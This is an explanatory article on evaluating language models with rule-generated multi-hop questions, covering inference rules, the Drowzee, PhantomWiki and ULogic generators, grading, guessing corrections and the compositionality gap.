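# Testing language models with rule-generated questions whose answers are written nowhere

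## Answers that follow from known facts but are written nowhere

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict which words come next. It can answer many questions correctly simply because the answers appeared in that text. To test whether a model can also combine facts, researchers look for questions whose answers are written nowhere but follow from known facts by a fixed rule. A computer can generate thousands of these questions and work out the correct answers.

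Suppose one sentence in a guidebook places a noodle shop in Kyoto, and one sentence in an encyclopedia places Kyoto in Japan. The relation "located in" is transitive, which means that if A is in B and B is in C, then A is in C. So the question "In which country is the shop?" has a definite answer, Japan, even though neither sentence mentions both the shop and Japan, and quite possibly no sentence anywhere does.

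### Facts, rules and hops

In this literature, a fact is a statement with a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Kyoto, located in, Japan). The subject is an entity, such as a person, a place or a year. The object is either another entity or an attribute, such as "fast". Test builders often draw on Wikidata, a public database that volunteers edit, which stores much of its content in roughly this form. An inference rule is a pattern that yields a new fact, called a derived fact, from one or more given facts, called premises. A derived fact is an unstated conclusion if it appears in neither the model's training text nor its prompt.

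A few rules generate most of the questions. In the rules below, e, f and g stand for entities, r, s and t for relations, and a and b for attributes.

| Rule | In symbols | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | (e, r, f) ⇒ (f, r, e) | Barack is married to Michelle, so Michelle is married to Barack |
| Inversion | (e, r, f) ⇒ (f, s, e) | Ann is a parent of Ben, so Ben is a child of Ann |
| Negation | (e, r, a) ⇒ (e, not r, b), where b is the opposite of a | Jupiter is big, so Jupiter is not small |
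| Implication | (e, r, a) ⇒ (e, s, b) | A dog is a mammal, so a dog has hair |
| Composition | (e, r, f) and (f, s, g) ⇒ (e, t, g) | Ann is a sister of Ben and Ben is a parent of Cleo, so Ann is an aunt of Cleo |
| Transitivity | composition with r = s = t | Leopards are faster than sheep and sheep are faster than snails, so leopards are faster than snails |

Kassner, Krojer and Schütze (2020) use similar notation in *Are Pretrained Language Models Symbolic Reasoners Over Knowledge?*, where they trained a model from scratch on artificial facts to see which rules it would learn. Their rules also include equivalence, where two relations have the same meaning ("can" and "is able to"). They write negation with a two-way arrow, which works because every attribute in their artificial vocabulary has exactly one opposite. It fails in ordinary language, where something that is not small may be medium-sized.

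Other papers use some of the same names a little differently. In *Drowzee* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024), which generates test questions about real facts, negation means that if a statement is true, its denial is false. This rule adds no knowledge, but it makes it easy to generate questions whose right answer is "no". *Group Representation Theory for Knowledge Graph Embedding* (2019) defines a narrower kind of implication, the subrelation, in which the two entities stay the same and only the relation changes. For example, if y is the mother of x, then y is a parent of x.

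Composition is the rule that matters most for what follows. Varzi (2006) defines it formally in *A Note on the Transitivity of Parthood*: x stands in the composed relation R/S to y if and only if there is some z such that x stands in R to z and z stands in S to y. For example, an aunt is a sister of a parent, and the parent is the middle term. Language model researchers call the middle term the bridge entity. In the noodle shop example, it is Kyoto. A hop is a step from one entity to the next through a single fact, so a question that needs two facts is a two-hop question. It names the entity at the start of the chain (the head entity) and asks for the one at the end, without naming the bridge entity.

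Many papers write relations as functions, so that r(e) is the entity that relation r leads to from e. A two-hop fact is then r₂(r₁(e₁)) = e₃, with e₂ = r₁(e₁) as the bridge. For longer chains, *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) defines a k-hop fact by e₍ᵢ₊₁₎ = rᵢ(eᵢ) for i from 0 to k − 1, which leaves k − 1 bridge entities between the subject and the answer. With function notation, the composed relation doesn't need a name. This is useful because English has a word for some composed relations, such as "aunt", but no single word for others, such as "the city where one's spouse was born". The notation also requires each step to have exactly one result. A person has one birth year but may have several siblings, so a test builder must either leave out relations with several answers or ask for all of them.

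The number of hops depends on both the question and the facts that serve as premises. *PhantomWiki* (Gong, Stankevičiūtė and colleagues, 2025) generates fictional families and describes them in short articles that mention only immediate relatives. A question about someone's nephew therefore takes two hops, through a sibling and that sibling's son, but would take one if the articles listed nephews. A question about a second cousin takes five.

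### When a rule can be trusted

The method works only if the derived fact is true, which requires the relation to keep one sense throughout. "Part of" is the classic problem case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mereology* (2003) collects the usual counterexamples to its transitivity. A handle is part of a door and the door is part of a house, yet one hesitates to call the handle part of the house. My fingers are part of me and I am part of a team, yet my fingers are not part of the team. Varzi replies that "part" has a narrower sense in these sentences. Parthood in the plain sense is transitive, but functional parthood need not be. The handle is a functional part of the door but not of the house, though it is still part of the house in the plain sense because it adds to the house's mass and fills some of its space.

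"Located in" has the same weakness. The page *Property:Located in*, on the documentation wiki for the database tool Semantic MediaWiki, treats the relation as transitive but gives a counterexample: Turkey is located in both Europe and Asia, while regions within Turkey are in only one or the other. Defining "located in" as "wholly inside" removes the problem, because Turkey is then not located in Europe. Locations can also change over time. Li and colleagues illustrate transitivity with Haruki Murakami, who is located in Kyoto, which is located in Japan. Murakami can move, so the inference that he is in Japan is sound only while he is in Kyoto.

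A test program that applies a rule to a loosely defined relation will mark some correct answers as wrong, and these errors can't be detected from the score.

### What is absent, and from where

One reason true conclusions go unwritten is that there are too many to write down. If a text puts n items in order by stating only how each compares with its neighbour, it gives n − 1 premises, and (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 further facts follow by transitivity. For a hundred items, that is 99 premises and 4,851 derived facts. Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Logical Capabilities of Large Language Models via Out-of-Context Representation Learning*, built some of their tests this way, training on neighbouring pairs and asking about pairs at least two places apart.

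People also leave out what readers can fill in. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) describes a reporting bias in text, in which writers dwell on unusual events and take ordinary facts for granted. Databases have similar gaps. *Class Order Disorder in Wikidata and First Fixes* (2024) points out that Wikidata does not compute the consequences of its own statements, even for transitive relations such as "subclass of".

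An answer can be "absent from the training text" in different senses, and the sense a tester chooses determines what they control.

In the simplest case, only the conclusion is missing from the training data. The premises are real facts that appear there, and the tester picks pairs of them that nobody is likely to have joined. Only this design shows how a model uses knowledge it acquired through ordinary training. However, the tester has to guess that the conclusion is absent, because most developers do not publish their training data. To make that guess more reliable, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, assembled a stand-in corpus of about 4.8 billion documents from six public collections. They removed every question whose head entity and answer appeared together in any one document, then repeated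 the check with Google searches. This filter is much stricter than searching for the conclusion itself, but it cannot prove that the conclusion is absent from a training corpus that no outsider has seen.

Alternatively, the tester can invent the premises too. The conclusion is then written nowhere, because the people and places in it do not exist, so the tester doesn't need to search for it. The tester must still decide how the model will learn the premises.

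One way to supply the facts is to put them in the prompt, or "in context". PhantomWiki does this with a new fictional world for every evaluation. Gong and colleagues explain the need with Mozart's date of birth. A correct answer cannot show whether the model deduced the date, looked it up or remembered it. Altering real facts can introduce contradictions, since an article that moved Mozart's birth to 2025 would conflict with one in which he might have met Beethoven. With an invented world, the tester knows every premise the model has to work with and can set the number of hops and the amount of irrelevant text. But because the premises are in the prompt, the test measures reasoning over a text and reveals little about how the model uses what it learned earlier.

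The other way is to train the invented facts into the model's weights, the numbers that store what it learns, so that the prompt contains the question but none of the premises. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) further trained existing models on facts about made-up couples, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The tester decides which facts appear in the same document, and can ask about each fact separately before asking the two-hop question. Kassner and colleagues trained a model from scratch on artificial facts, so they knew every sentence it had seen. This method may be unrealistic, because a model might not store a few hundred invented facts, learned through repeated paraphrases, the same way it stores facts that appeared in thousands of different contexts.

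### Explicit and latent reasoning

Whether a model writes down its intermediate steps is a separate question from where its premises come from. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, illustrates the difference by asking who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. A model may write that Swift was born in 1989, that Camilo José Cela won the prize that year, and that the answer is therefore Cela. If told to answer immediately, it may write only "Camilo José Cela".

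When a model writes out its steps, it is using explicit reasoning, also known as chain of thought. When it gives only the answer, it is using latent reasoning, provided it did combine the two facts. The survey *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2025) defines both formally. In explicit reasoning, a model given a question x first generates written steps y₁, …, y_T and then an answer a that depends on both x and those steps. In latent reasoning (called "implicit" reasoning in the survey), internal states h₁, …, h_L replace the written steps, and the model outputs only a.

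Once the model has written "1989", the rest of the task is a one-hop question of a kind it may well have seen in training. If it doesn't write the year down, it has to find the year and use it in a single pass, and readers can't check whether it did. A correct answer alone doesn't show that there were two steps. *Layer-Order Inversion* notes that it is unclear whether models break such a question into single hops or store the composed relation ready-made. To find out, researchers have to look for traces of the bridge entity in the model's internal states.

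Where the premises appear and whether the intermediate steps are written out are independent distinctions, but the vocabulary tends to blur them. Shaki and colleagues call reasoning "out-of-context" when the premises appeared only in training, while Evans uses the same phrase when the intermediate steps are missing from the text. Suppose a model reads two invented facts in its prompt and replies in one word. This is out-of-context reasoning by Evans's definition, but Shaki and colleagues would count it as in-context because the premises are in the prompt.

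### What a right or wrong answer leaves open

A model cannot have recalled an answer that is written nowhere, but it may have reached the answer through a shortcut, which is a way to get it right without making the intended inference. Yang and colleagues discuss two shortcuts, using an unfinished sentence about where the Summer Olympics took place in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The sentence breaks off after "the country of". The correct completion is the United States, because she was born in 1984, when the United States hosted the Games. But "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" often appear together in training text, so a model might produce the country from that association without using any fact about the Olympics. "United States" also follows "the country of" very often, so a model might give the same answer whoever the sentence was about.

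Testers can check a question by deleting part of it. If a model still answers correctly without the person's name, the question doesn't test knowledge of that person. Names can also give away the answer. "University of Washington" reveals the university's country, and a Japanese name would do the same for the noodle shop. Answers with few possible values, such as blood types, are easy to guess. Invented entities remove associations from earlier training but don't prevent lucky guesses. Every derived fact is true, so a model that always answers "yes" would get full marks on a yes-or-no test made only of derived facts. Testers therefore add false statements or reverse the question, asking whether it is wrong that A is smaller than B.

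Wrong answers are no easier to interpret. The model may not know one of the premises, so careful studies count a two-hop failure only when the model answers both single-hop questions correctly. If the relation is unfamiliar, the model may not know the rule. Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) point out in *SynthWorlds* that a failure on invented facts may mean that the reasoning is too hard, or only that the model is missing the background knowledge it normally relies on. To separate these explanations, they build the same world twice, once with real names and once with invented ones. Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent and Toronto becomes Metrovale, but every link between them stays the same. The difference in score between the two worlds measures how much familiar names help. More broadly, Balesni and colleagues note that artificial set-ups can produce spurious failures just as real facts can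 produce spurious successes, so it seems right to check both kinds of test for spurious results.

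## How a generator turns facts and rules into questions

Li and colleagues published Drowzee in 2024 to find what they call fact-conflicting hallucinations, which are fluent answers that contradict established facts. The tool is a convenient example because it covers the whole process, from a public database to graded answers, and nobody writes the individual questions. They used a program because facts change, so a hand-written test needs constant repair, and because simple questions, such as whether Haruki Murakami has won the Nobel Prize, often fail to expose errors that appear once a question combines several facts.

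### Deriving new facts

The program starts with a list of relations and a list of entities in nine subject areas, including geography, health and mathematics. For each entity and each relation, it queries Wikidata for every fact in which the entity is the subject or the object. After simplifying and filtering the results, Li and colleagues had 1,647,206 facts and 54,483 entities, or about 30 facts per entity.

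The next step uses Prolog, a programming language in which the programmer writes down facts and rules and then puts queries to them. In Prolog, the transitivity of "bigger" looks like this:

`bigger(X, Z) :- bigger(X, Y), bigger(Y, Z).`

Capital letters are variables, `:-` means "if", and the comma between the two conditions means "and". If elephants are bigger than horses and horses are bigger than cats, Prolog can confirm that elephants are bigger than cats. If a query leaves the entities open, Prolog returns every pair that satisfies the rule, and each pair becomes a derived fact. Drowzee applies every rule to all the facts it fits, but a very large set of facts can crash the interpreter, so Li and colleagues loaded only a sample of entities for each query.

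Drowzee has rules for negation, symmetry, inversion and transitivity, and it chains these into composite rules. For example, a composite rule can state that two people took part in the same war if some war W appears in a fact about each of them. One of Drowzee's test questions involves Dmitry Karbyshev, a Russian general who served in both world wars, and Louis Bernacchi, a physicist who served in the Royal Naval Volunteer Reserve in the First World War. Prolog finds that the First World War satisfies the rule, and returns the pair. In multi-hop terms, the path runs from Karbyshev to the war and then backwards along the second fact to Bernacchi, with the war as the bridge entity.

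Symmetry on its own produces no questions because it only restates a known fact. For example, saying that Murakami is a different person from the judoka Haruki Uemura is the same as saying that Uemura is a different person from Murakami. Li and colleagues therefore use symmetry mainly inside composite rules.

### Writing a question and its opposite

The generator turns each derived fact into an English question using a template that depends on the grammar of the relation. For a verb phrase such as "killed by", the question asks whether the subject was killed by the object. For a noun phrase such as "place of birth", it asks whether the two entities have the same place of birth. A language model then tidies the wording.

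The answer to the plain question is always "yes", so the generator also makes questions with the answer "no" by adding a negation or swapping in an antonym. For example, Li and colleagues first ask whether Crohn's disease and Huntington's disease could share similar symptoms and signs (yes), then whether the two diseases have "totally different" symptoms and signs (no). Software engineers call this metamorphic testing, which means changing an input in a way that should change the output predictably and checking whether it does.

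The antonym has to be an exact denial. Two diseases that share even one symptom can still have different symptoms, though not totally different ones. *Detecting LLM Fact-conflicting Hallucinations Enhanced by Temporal-logic-based Reasoning* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes an extended version of the tool that uses the same example but omits the word "totally" from the question, while the expected answer is still "no". A model that correctly answers "yes" is therefore marked wrong.

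The prompt tells the model to think step by step, answer "yes", "no" or "I don't know", and then list the facts it used. It includes a worked example about whether any James Cameron film came out while Barack Obama was president. The sample reply opens with "Yes", names *Avatar* (2009), and only then lists the dates of the presidency and the film. A model that copies this format gives its answer before it writes any steps. The list that follows justifies the answer, but may or may not describe how the model reached it. Drowzee therefore falls somewhere between a test of explicit reasoning and a test of latent reasoning.

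### Grading the justification

A model can say "yes" for the wrong reasons, so Drowzee grades the listed facts. A program extracts subject–relation–object facts from the model's reply, with GPT-4 handling sentences too complex for it. Drowzee then arranges these facts as a graph, in which entities are nodes and relations are edges, and builds a second graph from the true facts behind the question. It compares the two with Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of items that two sets have in common by the number of different items in both together:

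J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Drowzee scores the nodes and edges separately, counting synonyms as matches, and the reply passes only if both scores reach 0.8. It labels the failure an inference error if only the edges fall short, meaning that the model connected things wrongly, and a knowledge error if only the nodes do.

The threshold is strict under this formula. If the answer key contains four relations and the model lists those four plus one more, the score is 4/5, or 0.8, which just passes. With two extra relations, the score is 4/6, or about 0.67, and the reply fails even if everything in it is true. When the key contains three relations or fewer, one extra relation is enough to fail.

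Li and colleagues set the threshold by examining 270 replies, 30 from each subject area. They report that at 0.8 the grader classified all of them correctly, and they estimate from this that 99.6% of the replies it flags are real errors. They used Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the probability of success on the next trial, after n successes in n trials, as (n + 1)/(n + 2), here 271/272. The estimate is probably too favourable because they chose the threshold on the same 270 replies.

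The Karbyshev question shows why it helps to grade a model's reasons as well as its answer. Llama 2 7B, a small open model, answered correctly that the two men had fought in the same war. But it also claimed that Karbyshev was born in 1960, fought in the Chechen wars and was alive during the Second World War. Grading only the "yes" would have given the model full marks. When Li and colleagues supplied the relevant facts, its answers returned to normal, which suggests it had lacked the knowledge, not the ability to combine it.

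The grader can also miss wrong answers, because the published algorithm leaves the "yes" or "no" out of its comparison. For example, Mistral 7B listed correct facts about the Canadian federal election of 1874 and then denied that the election applied to Canada. An error like this counts only if the false conclusion is among the relations that the program extracts.

### Results for the models of 2023

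Li and colleagues tested six models on 7,200 generated questions. Error rates ranged from 24.7% for GPT-4 to 59.8% for the worst model. GPT-3.5, which then powered ChatGPT, made errors on 42.1%. Among the open models, Llama 2 70B and Mixtral 8x7B did better than GPT-3.5, and smaller models from the same families did worse. Mathematics and the natural sciences were generally the hardest subjects, perhaps because many of the questions concerned obscure astronomical objects. All six models date from 2023, so these figures don't describe any model in use today.

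About half of the errors were inference errors and about 40% were knowledge errors, with some replies showing both. Li and colleagues conclude that poor reasoning was the main cause, but their evidence is weak. They used GPT-4 to sort the errors, and when they checked 100 of its decisions by hand, about 71% were right. Sorting mistakes could easily explain the gap of ten percentage points between the two types.

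Transitive questions produced the most errors, followed by composite ones, but the two switched places when Li and colleagues added GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models in 2025. GPT-4o made errors on 28.1% of the questions, slightly more than GPT-4.

Drowzee counts "I don't know" as correct, on the grounds that an honest refusal is not a hallucination. That is reasonable for a study of hallucination, but it makes the scores a poor measure of reasoning. A model that refused every question would have an error rate of zero. Suppose one model refuses 40% of the questions and gets half of the rest wrong, while another answers everything and gets 35% wrong. The first has a lower error rate, 30%, though its answers are much less reliable.

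Li and colleagues also don't describe any check that the derived facts aren't already written somewhere. Inversion and negation each need only one premise, and the result is often already in print. For example, any biography that says Obama was born in Honolulu also answers the question of whether Honolulu is his birthplace. Some composite conclusions will be in print too, since journalists like to point out that two authors have won the same prize. Without a filter like the one Yang and colleagues use, a correct answer may be plain recall, so a wrong answer is more informative if the answer key is right.

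### Questions about time

The 2025 version adds questions about when events happened relative to one another. It expresses them in metric temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time that can include lengths of time, such as "within 40 years". Li and colleagues wrote rules that translate any formula in this language into Prolog. The resulting program works out the years for which the statement is true, and the answer to a question about a given year depends on whether that year is among them.

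Their examples use two periods, the Victorian era (1837–1901) and the life of Charles Dickens (1812–1870).

| Operator | What the question asks | Years for which the answer is yes | Year asked about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finally, 0 to 40 | Is it the Victorian era at some point in the next 40 years? | 1797–1901 | 1800: yes |
| Globally, 30 to 50 | Is it the Victorian era throughout the 30th to 50th years from now? | 1807–1851 | 1800: no |
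| Next | Is it the Victorian era next year? | 1836–1900 | 1836: yes |
| Until, 10 to 20 | Is Dickens alive continuously until some Victorian year 10 to 20 years from now? | 1817–1861 | 1800: no |

For "finally", the program subtracts the longest wait from the start of the era (1837 − 40 = 1797) and the shortest wait from its end (1901 − 0 = 1901). For "globally", the era must have begun by the near end of the window and still be going on at the far end, which gives 1837 − 30 = 1807 and 1901 − 50 = 1851. Formulas can be nested, so the generator can make questions of any complexity. Li and colleagues prove that their translation is sound and complete, meaning that it finds all the right years and no wrong ones. The proof covers the step from stored dates to answers, but not the accuracy of the dates themselves.

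One sample question asks whether the original *Ben 10* television series "finally" aired between the first and the third year after 2000. The series ran from 2005 to 2008, so the answer is no. Claude 3.5 gave both dates correctly but then said they fell between 2001 and 2003, a clear failure of inference.

On 1,800 such questions, nine models had error rates between 16.7% and 39.2%. Each model did better on these than on the 7,200 questions without temporal logic. This seems to conflict with the claim in both papers that models are particularly weak on time, but the two sets differ in so many ways that the comparison is weak evidence. "Finally", "globally" and "until" caused the most errors and negation the fewest. Some of these errors may come from the wording. The templates ask whether an event "globally" happened within a time frame, and few readers would understand this logical sense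 of the word without an explanation.

### What makes an item valid

A generated question is valid if its answer in the key is correct. This requires a rule that suits the relation, premises that are true at the relevant time, and a basis for every "no" answer.

Whether a rule suits a relation depends on what the relation means, and its grammar is a poor guide.

| Relation | Symmetric? | Transitive? | Reason |
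|---|---|---|---|
| Is wholly inside | No | Yes | Whatever is inside Kyoto is also inside Japan |
| Is older than | No | Yes | Ages form a single order |
| Borders | Yes | No | France borders Germany and Germany borders Poland, but France does not border Poland |
| Is different from | Yes | No | Murakami is different from Uemura and Uemura from Murakami, but Murakami is not different from himself |
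| Comes directly after | No | No | 7 comes directly after 6 and 6 directly after 5, but 7 does not come directly after 5 |
| Has the same birthplace as | Yes | Yes | Each person has only one birthplace |
| Fought in the same war as | Yes | No | A person can fight in several wars |

Karbyshev illustrates the last row. He fought in the same war as Bernacchi, and in the same war as any soldier who served only in the Second World War. It doesn't follow that Bernacchi and that soldier fought in the same war.

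In the 2025 paper, Li and colleagues match rules to relations by grammatical type and allow both symmetry and transitivity for noun phrases, such as "place of birth" and "genre". Taken literally, symmetry would turn "Honolulu is the place of birth of Barack Obama" into "Barack Obama is the place of birth of Honolulu". The question template is about whether two entities *share* a birthplace or a genre, which suggests a more sensible reading. Under that reading, transitivity holds for birthplaces but not for genres, because a film can have several genres. A horror film shares a genre with a horror comedy, which shares one with a romantic comedy, but the horror film and the romantic comedy may have none in common.

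Li and colleagues assume that someone has already decided which rule fits which relation, and they don't explain how. Transitive questions caused the most errors in 2024, but some of those errors may have been models correctly rejecting conclusions that came from a misapplied rule.

Premises can also go out of date. If Murakami wins the Nobel Prize, "no" will stop being the correct answer to whether he has won it. Rerunning the generator updates the answer key, but a model whose training data ended before the change could then lose marks for giving the answer that used to be correct. Putting a date in the question, as in the temporal questions, avoids this problem.

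The hardest part is justifying a "no". If a fact is absent from Wikidata, it may be false, or nobody may have entered it. Prolog treats both cases the same, returning "no" whenever it cannot derive a statement from its facts and rules. Suppose a generated question is whether two novelists have won any of the same awards. If their only shared award is a minor prize missing from the database, the answer key will contain "no" instead of "yes". Loading only a sample of entities makes this error more likely, since the program may lack facts that Wikidata contains.

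Drowzee's original negation rule is safe because it starts from a fact in the database and concludes that the denial of that fact is false. As printed in the 2025 version, the rule derives "not r" from the absence of r, which an incomplete database does not support. A generator can still get reliable negatives from relations that allow only one value. If the database gives someone's birthplace as Honolulu, that person was not born in Chicago. Invented worlds such as PhantomWiki avoid the problem because their creators know every fact in them. RuleTaker, a test that puts short lists of facts and rules in the prompt, avoids it by stipulating that anything that cannot be proved is false.

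Sometimes the right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. Li and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a list of wildfires from 2023, most of them without dates, and asked whether the North African fires were the earliest. The model answered "yes" because those fires came first in the list. Their position didn't justify that answer, but "no" would have been no better supported. A test that scores only "yes" and "no" can't include questions like this one.

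### Allowing for guesses

On a yes-or-no test, even a model that knows nothing will get about half the answers right. The usual correction assumes that it knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, with an even chance of being right each time. Its accuracy a is then

a = k + (1 − k)/2, which gives k = 2a − 1.

On a test with two equally likely options, an accuracy of 70% therefore corresponds to a model that answers 40% of the questions without guessing. Out of 100 questions, it answers those 40 correctly, guesses on the other 60, and gets 30 of the guesses right. With m equally likely options, the share answered without guessing is k = (a − 1/m)/(1 − 1/m), where a is the accuracy, so 70% on a four-option test corresponds to a share of 60%.

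The correction suits a later study that uses the same kind of question, *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025). It doesn't apply to Drowzee's own error rates, because Drowzee permits refusals and grades justifications. Sun, Li and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on Drowzee, wanted questions that models were unlikely to have seen in training, so that they could compare how sure a model is with how often it is right. They generated 10,000 questions, 200 for each combination of ten subjects and five types of reasoning (composite, inverse, negation, temporal and transitive). They reviewed the relations by hand, removed ambiguous ones and kept 476. Each model had to answer "yes" or "no", even if unsure, and then estimate the probability that it was right.

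| | Correct | Average stated confidence | Share known if the rest are even guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 35% | 94% | −30% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61% | 94% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 86% | 26% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 94% | 26% |
| o1 | 73% | 95% | 46% |
| People (2,000 of the questions) | 66% | 70% | 32% |

The last column applies the formula above to the accuracies that Sun and colleagues report. Its first entry, −30%, is impossible because the share of answers a model knows can't be negative. GPT-3.5 scored below chance, so it was not guessing evenly between "yes" and "no". It may have learned false information, or it may have given one answer more often on a test where the other was more common. If 65% of the correct answers were "yes", a model that always said "no" would score 35%, the same as GPT-3.5. Sun and colleagues balanced subjects and types of reasoning but don't report the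 balance of "yes" and "no", so the other entries in the column are also rough. Test builders can prevent this problem by including equal numbers of each answer and reporting accuracy on them separately.

Stated confidence hardly varied between models, while accuracy varied by a factor of two. Within a single model, confidence tracked accuracy to some extent. When o1's confidence was ten points lower, its accuracy was about 28 points lower. People who said they were certain were right 81% of the time, about the same as GPT-4o, but at 50% confidence they were right 54% of the time, which made them slightly underconfident. In another experiment, people who saw a model's answer before revising their own gained 5.6 percentage points in accuracy, but their overconfidence grew by 4.2 points. When they also saw the model's stated confidence, their overconfidence grew by 7.6 points.

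For the human comparison, Sun and colleagues picked 2,000 questions and checked by hand that each was unambiguous. The models' scores on these questions also give a hint about the quality of the answer key. o1's accuracy was 81%, compared with 73% on the full set, and GPT-4o's was 68%, compared with 63%. If a share w of the keys is wrong, a model whose true accuracy is a will score a + w(1 − 2a), because it loses marks for right answers and gains some for wrong ones. To explain the whole difference, w would have to be about 13% for o1 and 14% for GPT-4o, and the closeness of these two estimates is some evidence that wrong keys are the cause. But the two Llama models scored about the same on both sets, and GPT-3.5, which should have gained from wrong keys, did not, so the checked questions may simply have suited the stronger models. In either case, the measured overconfidence depends on the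 questions, and for o1 it was 22 points on the full set and 15 on the checked one.

### Building longer rules

Drowzee uses rules to combine facts about named entities. *Can LLMs Reason with Rules?* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models accept a rule itself. One example is that person X cannot eat food Y if Y contains a substance Z that X is allergic to. The rule names no specific person or food, so a model can't answer by recalling facts about one.

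Wang and colleagues' collection, ULogic, starts with short rules that GPT-4 drafted about 32 general categories such as person, food and vehicle. A program removed malformed drafts, such as those whose premises don't connect the variables X and Y. GPT-4 then reviewed its own rules and discarded those it judged invalid. In a sample of 100 rules, it discarded 21, of which 19 were invalid, but only 40 of the 79 it kept were valid. The researchers therefore also had three people check each rule, and kept only the rules that all three approved. Between 37% and 54% of the rules passed, depending on the subject.

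Longer rules come from backward chaining, which works from a conclusion towards its premises. The program picks one premise of a rule, finds a second rule that has this premise as its conclusion, and replaces the premise with the second rule's premises. In the allergy example, it might replace "food Y contains substance Z" with "food Y is made from plant A, and plant A contains substance Z". The new rule has three premises and the same conclusion. Applying this step one to three times produced rules with up to six premises. ULogic has 14,647 rules, of which 7,967 are short and 6,680 were built by chaining.

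Wang and colleagues did not have the chained rules checked separately at this stage, because they reasoned that correct rules combine into correct rules. This is true of rules without exceptions, such as the transitivity of "older than", but everyday rules usually have exceptions. For example, refined peanut oil may contain almost none of the protein that causes the allergy, so the replacement in the allergy example is usually but not always right. If four rules each held independently in 90% of cases, all four would hold in about 66%.

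The test used a verified subset of 1,104 rules. GPT-4 and two versions of GPT-3.5 were asked about each rule in five different wordings, and also about a flipped version with the opposite conclusion. A model got credit only if it accepted the rule and rejected the flipped version. This guards against a bias towards "yes", since a model that accepts everything scores zero. A model that guessed independently on each version would score 25%. One that always gave the two versions opposite answers, but chose at random which to accept, would score 50%, so the correction for guessing depends on how the model guesses.

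People and all three models became less accurate as the number of premises rose from one to four, and the models fell further behind people on the more complex rules. GPT-4 did best overall, but worse than GPT-3.5 on rules that form a simple chain from X to Y. Wang and colleagues attribute this to excessive caution, which they call a "necessary bias". In their example, a person has a job that requires a certain skill, and cooking a certain food requires the same skill. The rule concludes that the person can cook the food, and the answer key marks it as true. GPT-4 rejected it, explaining that cooking also takes other knowledge, such as recipes and techniques. GPT-4 seems to be right, since a skill that a task requires may not be enough to perform it.

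## Questions about real facts, answered with and without written steps

Drowzee could not reliably separate missing knowledge from poor reasoning. A cleaner test uses only two-hop questions for which the model can answer each single-hop part. For example, a model may correctly give Taylor Swift's birth year as 1989 and name Camilo José Cela as the winner of the 1989 Nobel Prize in Literature, yet fail to name who won the prize in the year she was born. Researchers can ask such a question twice, once requiring an immediate answer and once letting the model write out its steps.

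### The compositionality gap

In 2022, Press and colleagues asked models in the GPT-3 family two-hop questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts. The models consistently missed some questions even though they could answer both parts. Press and colleagues called this failure the compositionality gap, and measured it as the share of two-hop questions a model gets wrong among those whose single-hop parts it gets right.

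Suppose a model can recall each of the two facts behind a question 90% of the time, independently of the other. It can then recall both facts for 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the questions, which is the most it can score without guesses or shortcuts. If it gets 45% of all the questions right, it has answered 45/81, or about 56%, of those for which it can recall both facts. The compositionality gap is the remaining 44%. The maximum score falls to 73% for three hops and 66% for four, so raw scores on long chains understate how well a model combines the facts it can recall.

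Independence is only a convenient assumption, since a model that knows one fact about a famous person probably knows others. The ceiling would be 90% if the model's missing facts always fell in the same questions and 80% if they never did. A score of 45% would therefore mean the model answered between 50% and 56% of the answerable questions. Careful studies avoid the assumption by testing both parts of every question and counting the questions for which the model knows both.

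The size of the gap also depends on which questions it is a share of. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, define it as a share of all questions, which would be 36% in the example above. However, the percentages they report are shares of only the questions whose parts the model gets right.

Researchers measured how often newer models fail a question even though they can answer its parts. They used 18 tasks. Some were factual, such as going from a book to its author's birth year, and others involved arithmetic or vocabulary, such as giving the Spanish for a word's opposite. Each prompt showed ten solved examples and asked for an immediate answer. Llama 3 3B, a small open model, failed between 20% and 100% of the questions whose parts it could answer, depending on the task. On four selected tasks, the failure rate on such questions fell from 72% for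 the smallest Llama 3 model, with one billion parameters, to 39% for the largest, with 405 billion. Nearly all of that improvement came among the smaller models, and the 405-billion-parameter model did no better than the one with 70 billion.

Khandelwal and Pavlick also tested two models that write out reasoning before they answer. DeepSeek-R1 had a gap of 31%, against 41% for DeepSeek-V3, which answers directly. OpenAI's o4-mini had a gap of 18%, against 49% for GPT-4o. It is odd that any gap remains when a model can write down the intermediate result. Part of it may come from the answer key. In the Spanish task, one of the four, the key gives "authentic" as the opposite of "bogus" and then translates it as "auténtico". A model that gave "authentic" when asked only for the opposite, but used "genuine" when answering the full question, would be marked wrong despite giving a good answer.

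### Keeping familiar pairs out of the test

The compositionality gap measures how often models fail, and it counts every correct answer as a success, even one that came from a shortcut. Yang and colleagues searched Dolma, a public training corpus, for documents that contained both the celebrity and the answer from each of Press and colleagues' celebrity questions. They found at least one such document for 85% of the 8,693 questions, including every question about the capital of a celebrity's country but only 21% of those asking for the country's name in Urdu. A model may not have used these associations, but a correct answer doesn't rule out that it did.

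Yang and colleagues used their stand-in corpus to screen such pairs out of their own test. They also discarded a model's answer if it listed several candidates or wrote the bridge entity first, as in "1984, United States". To see how much these precautions mattered, they built a second test without them but with almost the same mix of relations, and models scored about three times as high on it.

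The screening misses any pair that appears only in a developer's private data, such as licensed books or machine-written text. It can also miss pairs when a name appears as a nickname or in another alphabet. The filter can also be too strict, because two names may appear in the same long document without being connected. When Yang and colleagues repeated the check with Google, the high scores on certain kinds of question held up, which is reassuring but indirect evidence.

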